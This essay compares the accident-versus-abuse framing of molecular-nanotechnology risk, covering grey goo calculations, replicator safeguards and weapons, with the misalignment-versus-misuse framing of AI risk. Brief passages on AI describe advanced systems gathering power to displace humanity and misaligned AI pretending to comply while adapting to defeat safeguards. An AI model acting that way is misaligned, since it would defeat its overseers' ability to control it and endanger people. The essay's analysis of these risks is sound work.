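# Accident and Abuse in Nanotechnology Risk, Compared with Misalignment and Misuse in AI

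## Self-copying machines and the two kinds of danger

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things in which machines too small to see would build products by placing molecules precisely. Nobody has achieved it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to a general audience in 1986 and warned of its dangers, because some of the machines would be able to copy themselves. Drexler and others who took up the proposal divided these dangers into accidents, where the technology causes unintended harm, and abuse, where a person or government uses it to cause harm on purpose. They came to regard abuse as the greater danger. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence later made a distinction that looks similar, between misalignment and misuse. How closely the two distinctions match depends on what the nanotechnologists feared and what they counted as an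 accident.

The fears about self-copying machines concern only Drexler's version of nanotechnology. As the grantmaker Open Philanthropy points out, the broad official American definition also includes carbon nanotubes, the folding of DNA into designed shapes and the scanning tunnelling microscope, none of which lets anyone manufacture large objects by following a program.

### The assembler and the replicator

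The central machine is the assembler, which Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described as a molecular device that could build almost anything its instructions specified, including copies of itself. Drexler pictured a box supporting a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, with about a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts in the whole device. Behind the box, a reader runs along a tape whose bumps encode instructions, much as holes in a paper tape once directed machine tools. Conveyors bring up molecules, some to power the motors and some as building material. The arm moves each atom or small group of atoms into place on the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds it on contact, and the tape moves on. Drexler took the ribosome in living cells, which reads a strand of RNA and builds a protein to match, as proof that molecular machines can follow a program.

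A replicator is a machine that makes copies of itself. An assembler alone is not quite a replicator, because it needs energy, materials and instructions, so it also needs a tape, a reader and some machinery to process chemicals. In 1986, Drexler thought that with those parts added, a well-designed assembler system would differ from a replicator only in its programming, so the same machine could both build things and copy itself.

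Drexler estimated how long the machine would take to copy itself by dividing the number of atoms in it by the number it could place each second. Drexler assumed a rate of a million atoms a second. Fast enzymes process nearly that many molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could swing correspondingly faster, so a million strokes a second would be as slow for it as one stroke a minute is for a person. To estimate the machine's size, Drexler added up several arms at a million atoms each, other parts of similar complexity and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million, which Drexler raised to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, each copy would take 1,000 seconds, or a little under 17 minutes, which is about what a bacterium needs under good conditions.

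If one such replicator were placed in a bottle of suitable chemicals and did all the building itself, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, and a century's output would amount to a speck. But each copy also builds copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1000) machines. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, which gives 2^36, or about 68.7 billion, machines.

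Drexler's later milestones depend on the mass of one machine. If its billion atoms have on average the mass of carbon atoms, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. Dividing the total mass at a milestone by this figure gives the number of machines, and the base-2 logarithm of that number gives the number of doublings needed to get there from one machine.

| Total reached | Doublings needed | Time elapsed | Drexler's wording |
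|---|---|---|---|
| 68 billion machines | 36 | 10 hours | ten hours |
| One ton | about 65 | 18 hours | less than a day |
| Mass of the Earth | about 138 | 38 hours | less than two days |
| Mass of the Sun and planets | about 156 | 43 hours | another four hours |

The last step comes out nearer five hours than four, and nothing hangs on the difference.

A single escaped machine seemed to matter because the starting number has little effect on when the replicators reach a given total mass. Starting with a thousand replicators instead of one brings every milestone forward by ten doublings, which take less than three hours. For the same reason, a clean-up crew that destroyed 999 of every thousand machines would delay the growth by less than three hours. Slower copying would not help much either. At a tenth of the rate Drexler assumed, the replicators would reach a ton in about a week and the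 mass of the Earth in 16 days.

But Drexler ended the example by noting that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by two of Drexler's allies, Freitas and Merkle (2004), reprints the passage but stops where the replicators weigh a ton, before this condition appears. The condition matters because the example shows how quickly a replicator would use up whatever it can feed on, not that it could feed on anything outside the bottle.

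A catastrophe requires the second premise, that somebody will have built a machine able to live outdoors. Drexler supplied it in chapter 11 of the same book, which describes artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This is grey goo, the scenario in which free-ranging replicators, meaning ones that can copy themselves in the open environment, consume living matter on a large scale. Freitas and Merkle think "global ecophagy" is a more accurate name, since the machines would be turning the world's biomass into more of themselves. Unlike the first premise, which is close to pure arithmetic, the second is a claim about engineering, and advocates challenged it when they later argued that runaway replication was avoidable.

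Their preferred design had changed by then. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) recounts that Drexler's 1981 paper took living cells as its model, which led to the early interest in self-copying, while the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) took a non-biological approach. That approach led to the nanofactory, a stationary machine, perhaps small enough for a desk, with its molecular tools fixed inside. It joins nanoscale blocks into larger parts, then joins those into still larger ones, a scheme Merkle devised called convergent assembly. A nanofactory needs prepared chemicals and outside instructions, and a tool removed from it would be inert.

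### The advocates, and the technology in 2026

The people who argued over these dangers were a small group, and its leading members wanted the technology to arrive. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year of *Engines of Creation*, to inform the public and shape policy on molecular nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle, who worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center around 1990, wrote on how to design self-copying systems that could not survive in the wild. Robert Freitas published an analysis of ecophagy and possible defences in 2000, before writing the 2004 book with Merkle. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) in December 2002 to spread the technology's benefits while limiting its malicious uses. *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), by Phoenix and Drexler, set out the group's mature position.

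This matters when weighing how they divided the dangers. They understood the proposed machines better than almost anyone, and they also had a reason to want the most lurid fear about the machines dispelled.

As of late 2026, nobody has built an assembler, a molecular replicator or a nanofactory. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic survey, still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal. Laboratories can place or remove a few atoms at chosen spots, under extreme conditions. Some of the most direct work on Drexler's programme comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope examines a surface with a sharp tip. In the company's inverted version, tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat silicon chip is lowered onto them. When the chip touches a molecule in the right place,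 a pair of carbon atoms transfers from the molecule to the chip. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports such transfers at four degrees above absolute zero. The largest pattern made this way, an X, contains 18 carbon atoms.

A single transfer gave the intended result in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent, and the hardest step measured succeeded in 27 of 32. These yields are high for chemistry of this kind but low for manufacturing, because at 93 per cent a step, a run of a hundred steps would finish without error less than once in a thousand tries. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) redesigned the molecular tool so that it removed silicon in all 163 recorded trials, and they cut away structures of about ten atoms in sequence.

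Speed is a further obstacle. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI-controlled microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb on a copper surface. The job took 25 hours, at roughly a minute per move. At that pace, placing Drexler's billion atoms one at a time would take about 1,900 years, compared with the 1,000 seconds estimated in 1986. None of these instruments gathers its own materials or makes another instrument, so arguments about accident and abuse in molecular nanotechnology are still about designs rather than existing machines.

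### What counted as accident and what as abuse

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divided the dangers by source. He described one threat as "coming from the machines themselves", and grey goo is the chief case. The other comes from states, which could use the machines to arm themselves or oppress people. Drexler summed up the two as accidents and abuse.

Five years later, *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, drew the line slightly differently, by human intent. It defines peaceful uses as those in which any harm is an accident or an unintended consequence. In aggressive uses, someone intends the harm. The question for peaceful uses is whether fallible people of goodwill can use nanotechnology in a way that reduces the risk to others, and the book's answer is a clear yes. For aggressive uses, the question is whether anyone can keep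 the peace once armies have the technology, and the answer is only "an apprehensive maybe".

They also distinguished ordinary accidents, which happen in every industry, from "extraordinary accidents," which involve runaway self-copying machines. They expected ordinary accidents, such as chemical spills or drugs with harmful side effects, to become smaller and rarer, because richer societies with better control over materials can afford more safety. Their example of an extraordinary accident is the escape of a device about the size of a bacterium but tougher, which can eat a wide range of organic matter and could destroy the biosphere.

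Whether a machine copies itself does not determine whether a case is an accident or abuse. The 1991 chapter also lists programmable "germs" for warfare, replicating or not, among the possible weapons. The release of the same replicator is therefore abuse if someone intended it and an accident otherwise. But the chapter adds that any effort to build a replicator capable of running wild should count as an abuse of nanotechnology and not as a use of it. If a laboratory builds such a replicator out of curiosity, and it escapes containment through a faulty seal, the first definition makes this an accident because nobody intended the harm. Under the added rule, the laboratory had already committed abuse by building the replicator.

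The rule is a sensible guide to blame, but it excludes some of the most frightening cases from the accident category, which makes accidents look milder before anyone has weighed the evidence. Part of the gap between abuse and accident therefore comes from the definitions. Ranking abuse as the greater danger also had independent support, chiefly the argument that weapons would be easier to build than free-ranging replicators and would attract more money.

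By 2004 the terms "accident" and "abuse" were commonly paired. Freitas and Merkle proposed that society classify each application of nanotechnology by its risk of accident or abuse and regulate it accordingly, as it does with drugs. Drug rules range from light regulation of common remedies to bans on some narcotics.

### The same division applied to AI in 1986

Drexler applied the same scheme to AI as to nanotechnology. Chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* opens by presenting replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. For both, it considers the danger from the machines themselves and then the danger from states that use them. Drexler warned that advanced AI systems might, depending on their natures and goals, gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity. He concluded that the world cannot risk certain kinds of accidents with replicators,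 and that people must find ways to live with thinking machines and make them "law-abiding citizens". States could also use AI, like replicators, as an instrument of power. A government with sufficiently capable robots could prosper while discarding the people whose labour it now depends on.

The two remedies on the machine side differ, however. An engineer prevents an accident with a replicator by leaving out some ability it would need in the wild, or by containing it. Neither method depends on the replicator obeying the law. Drexler's phrase likens thinking machines to citizens, who can understand a rule and break it while pretending to comply, yet the chapter puts these machines under the same heading as grey goo.

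Sorting dangers by source, as in 1986, or by human intent, as in 1991, makes little difference for replicators. A mindless machine that escapes and does harm nobody wanted is an accident under both schemes. So is a thinking machine with its own goals, since the danger comes from the machine and no person intended it. But such a machine may be working towards the harmful result, which is not what people ordinarily mean by an accident.

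AI researchers now distinguish misalignment from misuse. A misaligned AI system pursues something its developer did not intend, while misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misuse seems to correspond to Drexler's category of abuse, and misalignment to his category of accidents. The second match is doubtful, because a misaligned AI may act as an adversary, adapting its behaviour to defeat safeguards, whereas an escaped replicator of the kind Drexler described would only go on copying itself.

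## Why runaway replication was held not to happen by accident

In 1986, Drexler thought that grey goo could "stem from a simple laboratory accident". Five years later, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit wrote in *Unbounding the Future* that a little care would prevent such accidents completely, and by 2004 Phoenix and Drexler wanted people to think about arms control instead. An engineering argument lies behind the change. Its pieces are scattered over many books and papers, but they fit together as four premises:

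1. A free-ranging replicator needs several difficult abilities at once, packed into one very small machine.
2. Machines break down by accident, but they do not gain complex new abilities by accident.
3. Nobody who makes products has a reason to add those abilities.
4. Engineers can design replicating machines whose copies do not inherit errors.

The last premise is needed because a machine that nobody designed to survive outdoors might otherwise evolve the ability to do so. If all four premises hold, grey goo can arise only if someone sets out to make it.

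### Five abilities in one machine

Freitas and Merkle reprint the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what grey goo would need. The machine must be able to move through the environment, and it needs a shell that is thin but tight enough to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light. It must carry a complete set of blueprints and the computers to read them, which take up a good deal of room even at this scale. It also needs a metabolism that breaks down whatever it meets into simple feedstock, and fabricators that turn the feedstock into new machinery. A nanofactory has only the fabricators, and adding the other four abilities would take substantial engineering. Phoenix and Drexler similarly argued that a molecular manufacturing system need not be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate by small steps.

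Metabolism looks like the hardest requirement. The assemblers that Freitas and Merkle favour would take their carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, whereas a wild replicator would have to digest wood, leaves and bacteria, and find the right elements in them. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) compared the composition of published designs for molecular machines with that of living things. Sulphur makes up between 4 and 8 per cent of the designs by weight but only 0.2 per cent of a human body. Because of the sulphur shortage alone, a machine built to such a design might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself if it lived on organisms. Better designs might need less sulphur, but someone would have to develop them.

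Self-reproduction in itself may not be very hard to achieve, since life managed it without a designer. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, suggests that among the astronomical number of possible molecular systems, a very large number may be able to reproduce, so designing one is not very difficult. He may well be right about copying in general, but the premise concerns copying outdoors, and an example in the Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* shows how different the two can be.

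The example compares two nanofactories. One makes nanoscale blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The other only assembles ready-made blocks supplied in cassettes, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. The simpler machine is much easier to turn into a self-replicator, because it need only build a block-stacking machine out of blocks. A self-copying version of the acetylene machine would need about a hundred times as much mechanism as the original. Yet the acetylene machine would be more useful to a hostile government that wanted the whole technology, and the block-stacker would stop copying itself as soon as the cassettes ran out. The Foresight Institute concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a test of the risk of accident or abuse. That supports the first premise, but it also counts against Merkle's view that self-replication is the ability regulators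 should watch.

A more troublesome objection, from Freitas's own study, is that a replicator does not have to eat everything. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from fairly simple machines that live on one uniform, energy-rich material. The classic examples are tyre rubber and the tar that binds asphalt. The world's roads hold about 3 × 10¹³ kilograms of asphalt, equal to 0.6 per cent of the mass of all living things, and cars would carry the replicators from one road to the next. Cotton, polyester, electrical insulation and paper money are similarly vulnerable. A machine that lives on one material needs only one kind of digestion and hardly any means of moving itself, so two of the five abilities become much easier to achieve. Freitas proposes regular monitoring and decontamination. These would limit the damage, but they do not show that the machine is hard to build.

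### Dynamite in the house

The best-known statement of the second premise is in *Unbounding the Future*: "Crashes and explosions occur in machinery by accident, but complex new capabilities don't." Most random changes to a machine make it worse. For example, a fault can disable a car's brakes, but no fault will enable the car to refine its own petrol.

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit tested the premise on what they called the Star Trek scenario, after a television episode about runaway "nanites". In this scenario, someone goes to great trouble to build a replicator the size of a bacterium that can eat almost anything and survive almost anywhere. The builder adds a few safeguards, perhaps a clock that shuts the machine off. Then the clock fails, or one machine builds a copy with a defective clock, and the copies spread without limit. They compared this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying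 on a safety catch. People might call the explosion an accident, but they thought the real problem was the dynamite.

The comparison is fair as a point about blame, but it does less to show that the scenario is unlikely. In the story, the builder supplies the complex ability on purpose, and the only accident is a broken clock, the kind of fault that does occur in machinery. Ruling the scenario out requires showing that nobody would install the dynamite, which is the purpose of the third premise.

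A deeper objection is that some engineers may want their machines to have abilities they did not plan. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) trace this ambition to a 1948 lecture on self-reproducing automata by the mathematician John von Neumann. He conjectured that complexity can increase above a certain threshold, but that below it the degree of organisation can only fall. He supposed that at the same threshold an object's structure becomes simpler than any description of what the object can do. An engineer working above the threshold has to build a machine and see what it does, rather than start with a list of functions and design a machine to perform them.

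Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that future engineers will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. Anyone who wants to fabricate life must want it to be able to grow more complex. People would then lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. This possibility fits neither accident nor abuse as Drexler used the words.

The usual reply to fears of accidental runaway replication is that a nanofactory would behave predictably. The philosophical essay *Nanomachine* distinguishes classical mechanisms from complex systems, whose many interacting parts produce unpredictable behaviour, and Drexler's group proposed classical mechanisms. Dupuy and Grinbaum answer that their worry does not depend on Drexler's machines. They cite scientists in Israel who in 2003 used DNA as a scaffold for building transistors from carbon nanotubes. This is a weak example,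 since the transistors did not copy themselves and the scientists got the result they wanted.

Freitas thought that replicators able to live on organic matter were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, but he conceded that they might emerge from deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps ones using genetic algorithms, which improve designs by repeated variation and selection. So the premise holds for machines that people design part by part, but is doubtful for those they breed or, in the case of AI, train.

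### Why a manufacturer would leave the abilities out

*Unbounding the Future* compares a car that runs on petrol with one that forages for fuel in the forest. The foraging car would be much harder to design, cost more to make and have more parts that could break. Merkle gave the molecular version of this argument at the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology. A bacterium has to synthesise all twenty amino acids and many other compounds, using elaborate systems of enzymes. It needs this ability because it lives in a hostile and changing world and would die out if it could not adapt. A machine in a factory receives the parts it needs. The ability to make them from scratch would use up time and energy and produce more waste, so a rigid design that depends on its supplies works better than a flexible one.

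The book therefore proposes a rule for engineers that no replicator should be able to run on a fuel that is plentiful in nature. If engineers follow this rule, a replicator could no more escape and breed in the wild than a car could run on tree sap. Some outdoor jobs, such as cleaning up pollution, require machines that can survive in nature, but a factory can build those machines, so they don't need to copy themselves.

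Phoenix and Drexler argue that manufacturers who want their capacity to grow quickly can use autoproductive systems rather than self-replicating ones. An autoproductive system can make another system like itself when people give it the materials and instructions, whereas a self-replicating machine completes the whole cycle unaided. The owner of a nanofactory could order it to make a second, and the two could then make two more, so capacity would double as a population of replicators does. But each doubling would require a delivery of chemicals and a command, and withholding either would stop the growth. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, makes a similar distinction. By his definition, an autonomous replicator contains both the machinery and the instructions to build a device like itself, and manufacturing does not need such a device.

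All this concerns people who want to sell things. Others might build free-ranging replicators to defend against dangerous ones. Drexler had proposed "active shields", automated systems that would hunt down dangerous replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), accepted that safeguards could prevent accidental replication in manufacturing, but he expected that a defensive "immune system" would eventually need to copy itself to keep up with increasingly sophisticated kinds of goo.

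Freitas replied that surveillance and a stock of non-replicating nanofactories, placed in advance and ready to turn out non-replicating defenders, should be enough. His study of 2000 gives the arithmetic. Suppose a defender takes a time *t* to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator takes a time τ to copy itself. The defenders can hold the replicators' numbers steady if

defenders' mass ≥ (*t*/τ) × replicators' mass.

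If a defender can destroy a replicator in 10 seconds and a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the replicators' mass are enough. A fixed stock of defenders works only until the replicators outgrow it, so the replicators must be detected early. Kurzweil agreed that such a stock would be sufficient at first, but expected it to fail once strong AI had merged with nanotechnology and the variety of machines in the environment had become large and complex. Jacobstein also allowed for replicating defenders, but only ones that depend on outside control. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought any such shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

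Armed forces are the other possible customers. *Unbounding the Future* calls the incentive to build a Star Trek replicator negligible "even from a military perspective", and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military value in grey goo. Kurzweil, however, expected self-replicating machines to find extensive military uses. The standard reply is that an army could cause more destruction with less effort by using weapons that do not replicate. This is reasonable, but it is a forecast about what armies will want, and they do not always want the most efficient weapon. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon, although the virus copies itself and nobody could have recalled it once it was released. An army that kept hardy replicators could also lose control of them by accident.

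The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology itself added two motives unrelated to efficiency. Someone might use grey goo for blackmail, because even one outbreak would be expensive to clean up. Irresponsible hobbyists might also release it for the challenge, as people already do with computer viruses. Neither case would be an accident in the sense used in the debate, but both show that the third premise applies mainly to manufacturers.

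### Keeping errors out of the copies

Suppose a company does use replicators, but only ones that operate in a tank of special chemicals. Over many generations, they might evolve into something that can operate outside the tank. According to Freitas and Merkle, evolution requires that the machines multiply, that their offspring resemble them, and that the resemblance be imperfect, so that new variants arise and pass on their differences. Any replicating machine has the first two properties, so engineers have to prevent evolution by removing the variation.

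One method is a checksum, a number that the machine calculates from its instructions and compares with the correct value before it builds anything. If the numbers differ, the machine stops or destroys itself. Another is to encrypt the instructions, so that a single error turns them all into nonsense instead of altering one feature. A third, which Merkle called the broadcast architecture, keeps the instructions outside the machine and transmits them to it.

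Drexler also argued that machines of this kind would be bad at evolving even without such precautions. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces his summary. To evolve, a system must regularly tolerate, and sometimes benefit from, small uncoordinated changes to its structure, and remain competitive after each one. Machines mostly cannot do this, although organisms can. If a mutation widens one pipe in a machine from a quarter inch to half an inch, the pipe no longer fits its valves and supports, and the machine fails unless they all happen to change at the same time. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that making a molecular system capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

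The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* raises a good objection to this. Evolution works on the stored description, not the body. If the description is highly compressed, changing one bit might widen both the pipe and every fitting, because the construction process would apply the change throughout. Freitas and Merkle's discussion of von Neumann contains an answer. Engineers can store a blueprint, which lists the parts and how they fit together, instead of a recipe, which lists the steps of construction. A small error early in a recipe can change everything that follows, as a mutation can in an embryo, whereas an error in a blueprint is more likely to spoil one part.

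A harder objection to answer is that a defect could spread without any change to the instructions, so a checksum or an encrypted blueprint would not detect it. Phoenix pointed out that a badly made robot arm might build further arms with the same defect. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold, and asked whether a replicator's designers had checked for anything similar. Even a rare defect could arise many times when machines copy themselves this fast. In Drexler's example of the bottle, ten hours of copying produces nearly 69 billion machines, so a defect that arises once in a billion copies would arise about 69 times.

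Yudkowsky thought random physical errors would be unlikely to turn a consciously designed machine into another one that works. An inherited flaw in an arm would also fall far short of giving a machine a shell and a metabolism that can digest wood. Engineers can probably make heritable mutation rare and nearly always harmful to the machine, but it seems too strong to say they can design it out entirely. For the remaining cases, they have to rely on the first premise, that a wild replicator needs many difficult things at once.

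### How much the argument proves

The advocates differed widely in how confident they were. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident at any point. Freitas called such an accident "highly unlikely", and *Unbounding the Future* made safety depend on a little care. The premises support the more cautious versions. They give good reason to think that a nanofactory of the kind Phoenix and Drexler described could not produce grey goo by malfunctioning, but they do not show that everyone will choose that kind of factory. Freitas (2006) conceded this in *Molecular Manufacturing* when he wrote that systems which can be made safe could also be made dangerous.

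Because nobody has built any of these machines, every claim about which design is easier, cheaper or more efficient is a prediction. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote *The Economist*, which wrote in 2003 that engineers would not know how to make nanomachines until they started building them. An advocate can answer that the danger is also uncertain, because if nobody can build a nanofactory, a machine that needs four more abilities is even further away.

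The argument that runaway replication would not happen by accident is sound as long as a nanofactory is easier to build than a replicator. In 1986, though, Drexler expected an assembler system to differ from a replicator only in its programming, which would have made the dangerous machine almost a by-product of the useful one. The argument became convincing after he and others worked out a different design on paper. Experience with building these machines might strengthen or weaken it.

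### If a replicator did get loose

Freitas spent only a few lines of his 2000 study on whether an accident was likely. He spent the rest on what would follow if the premises failed, calculating how fast free-ranging replicators could consume the living world and how soon anyone would notice. Freitas had a stake in the subject, since he worked for Zyvex, a company that aimed to build a limited form of assembler, but he published his assumptions along with his results. The programmer Hal Finney had a number of concerns about the study, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities.

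Freitas began with replicators that nothing slows down. The smallest plausible one has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and copies itself in 100 seconds. The world's biomass, meaning the total mass of living matter, is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Carbon accounts for 23 per cent of it, so replicators made mainly of carbon could reach a mass of roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If every new part goes to work as soon as it is ready, their mass after a time *t* is

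*M*(*t*) = *M*₀e^(*t*/τ),

where *M*₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. The mass has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², and the natural logarithm of that number is 76. The whole process therefore takes 76 copying times, or a little over two hours.

A single escaped machine could not produce the fastest form of runaway replication, because its copies would have too far to travel. Such small replicators would drift at about the speed of the wind, perhaps 10 metres a second, and would need about a month to cover the globe from one release site, compared with 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. A laboratory leak starts in one place, and only an attacker would arrange a million starting points, so an accident could not easily spread that fast.

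Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that chemical work of this kind releases about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. The Earth can get rid of the heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. The shortest possible time for the replicators' last doubling is then

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*),

where *E* is the heat released in that doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is its surface temperature in kelvins and *P* is the power it receives from the Sun. The constants ε and σ describe how well a warm surface radiates. The bottom line of the fraction is the power that the Earth can shed beyond what sunlight already supplies. At 285 kelvins, about 4 degrees above the temperature at which the model balances without replicators, this comes to roughly 10¹⁶ watts. Freitas's figures put *E* at about 5 × 10²³ joules, so the doubling takes 5 ×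 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

| Mean temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

This is the source of the study's best-known result, that ecophagy slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees would take around 20 months. Faster replicators would produce heat more quickly and be detected sooner. The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on the assumed waste heat. Drexler had suggested that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would leave almost no warning time. Freitas replied that no known design came close to that efficiency, and that machines able to digest every kind of living matter were likely to be inefficient.

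The figure of 20 months is rough even on his own assumptions. It covers only the last doubling, and he estimated elsewhere that the whole period in which heat limits growth lasts about twice as long. But he also assumed 100 megajoules of energy for every kilogram of biomass, although less than a quarter of the biomass could become machines, and a lower energy figure would shorten the time. Heat also starts to limit growth late. In an example with a temperature ceiling of 300 kelvins, the replicators grow freely until they weigh 50 million tonnes, about 0.001 per cent of the biomass. Their last 17 doublings then take about seven months.

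Replicators could avoid overheating the planet by working slowly, but Freitas estimated that they would still need to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biomass each year to outpace the natural recovery of forests and oceans. Consuming the biomass this slowly would take many years, and people sampling soil and water could find the machines in the meantime.

Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves defenders much less time. Airborne replicators might build themselves from the gases in the air and run on sunlight, forming a "grey dust" that blots out the Sun. If they started from a single machine and spread instantly, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and, by his measure, all of it about three and a half hours later. He proposes a defence using a net of extremely fine fibres carried by non-replicating machines, with 88 kilograms launched from each of a million sites.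 One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, which would be too slow unless better dust monitors gave an earlier warning. Even without that warning, the defenders could catch up, because the dust would stop growing exponentially once it shaded itself and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

Freitas wanted satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators, though not on simulating them. The Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, turned the same reasoning into a rule for developers that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Kurzweil thought such rules would probably work against accidental release but would not restrain a terrorist, who does not have to follow them.

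## Why deliberate weapons were held to be the greater danger

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called the theft and abuse of replicating assemblers "a different and greater problem" than accidents because it sets engineers against intelligent opponents. Engineers who guard against accidents have to contend with nature and clumsy users, but people who steal assemblers or use them to do harm are trying to defeat the safeguards, and they can learn from each failed attempt. A terrorist can also ignore rules for designing assemblers safely.

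That is a reason to think abuse is harder to prevent than accidents, and later writers added reasons to think it is also more likely. Weapons that do not copy themselves seemed easier to build than grey goo, and governments seemed likely to pay for them. Once rival governments had them, each would fear the other might strike first.

### Safeguards and opponents

Several safeguards can make an accident extremely unlikely if they fail independently. If each of three safeguards fails by chance once in a thousand cases, all three fail together only once in a billion. This calculation doesn't apply when someone switches off all three on purpose.

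The safeguards proposed for replicators are less effective against deliberate misuse than against accidents. A checksum detects random errors in a machine's instructions, but a person who rewrites the instructions can calculate a new checksum to match. Encryption does not stop someone who has the key. If the machines receive their instructions from a transmitter, anyone who controls it can also control them.

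*Unbounding the Future*, by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, describes a laboratory with a working space only a few thousandths of a millimetre across and walls a centimetre thick. To a device of that size, the walls are like walls several kilometres thick to a person. Researchers could build anything inside, even something dangerous by design, and only information could get out. This would protect almost perfectly against an accident, but it would do much less to stop a weapons designer, who may need only the information.

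The three writers therefore wanted regulators to control what people built outside such laboratories. Most users would have machines that could make approved products but not copies of themselves. The rules had to be loose enough that honest researchers would not need to break them. Even so, they thought it wise to assume that somebody would eventually escape the rules and build new weapons. Regulation was meant mainly to delay this until people had developed defences.

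Freitas also argued that self-interest helps prevent accidents, because companies lose customers and face lawsuits when their products fail, but that it does not restrain a government or a criminal who wants to do harm. Freitas pointed out that drug users obtain banned narcotics and outlaw regimes use prohibited poison gas. Some precautions help with both problems. A town's fire engines put out arson as well as accidental fires, and Freitas expected emergency services for nanotechnology to be equally versatile.

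### Weapons that do not copy themselves

In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler argued that weapons deserved more worry than grey goo because weapons would be "easier to build and more likely to draw investment".

Deliberate weapons were held to be easier to build than free-ranging replicators, which need many abilities. A weapon made in a nanofactory needs none of these abilities, because the factory builds it and an army supplies it. Armies have used non-replicating weapons throughout history, so the argument requires only a factory that makes better ones more cheaply.

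The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the same comparison in *Gray Goo is a Small Issue* (2003), written the day *The New York Times Magazine* ran an article about grey goo. The paper argues that goo would be extremely difficult to design and inefficient at copying itself, whereas several greater dangers might appear almost as soon as molecular manufacturing did. In 1986, Drexler had warned that people cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers. The paper rewrites this, his best-known warning, to say that people cannot afford "criminally irresponsible misuse of powerful technologies".

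In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) of the University of Maryland expected better versions of familiar arms, such as lighter guns that fire self-guided bullets. He also imagined sabotage devices as small as insects, which could enter a country undetected and disable its weapons at a set time. The number of weapons might matter more than how new they were. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit thought that a country with molecular manufacturing could go from a working prototype to mass production in days.

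Gubrud saw little military value in the weapon that most excited novelists, a replicating germ that kills people with certain genes. He thought it could be made, but that it would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose military ran without people. In his view, killing is easy, but doing it with impunity is hard when the enemy is well armed, so an army needs weapons that destroy the enemy's forces before they can respond.

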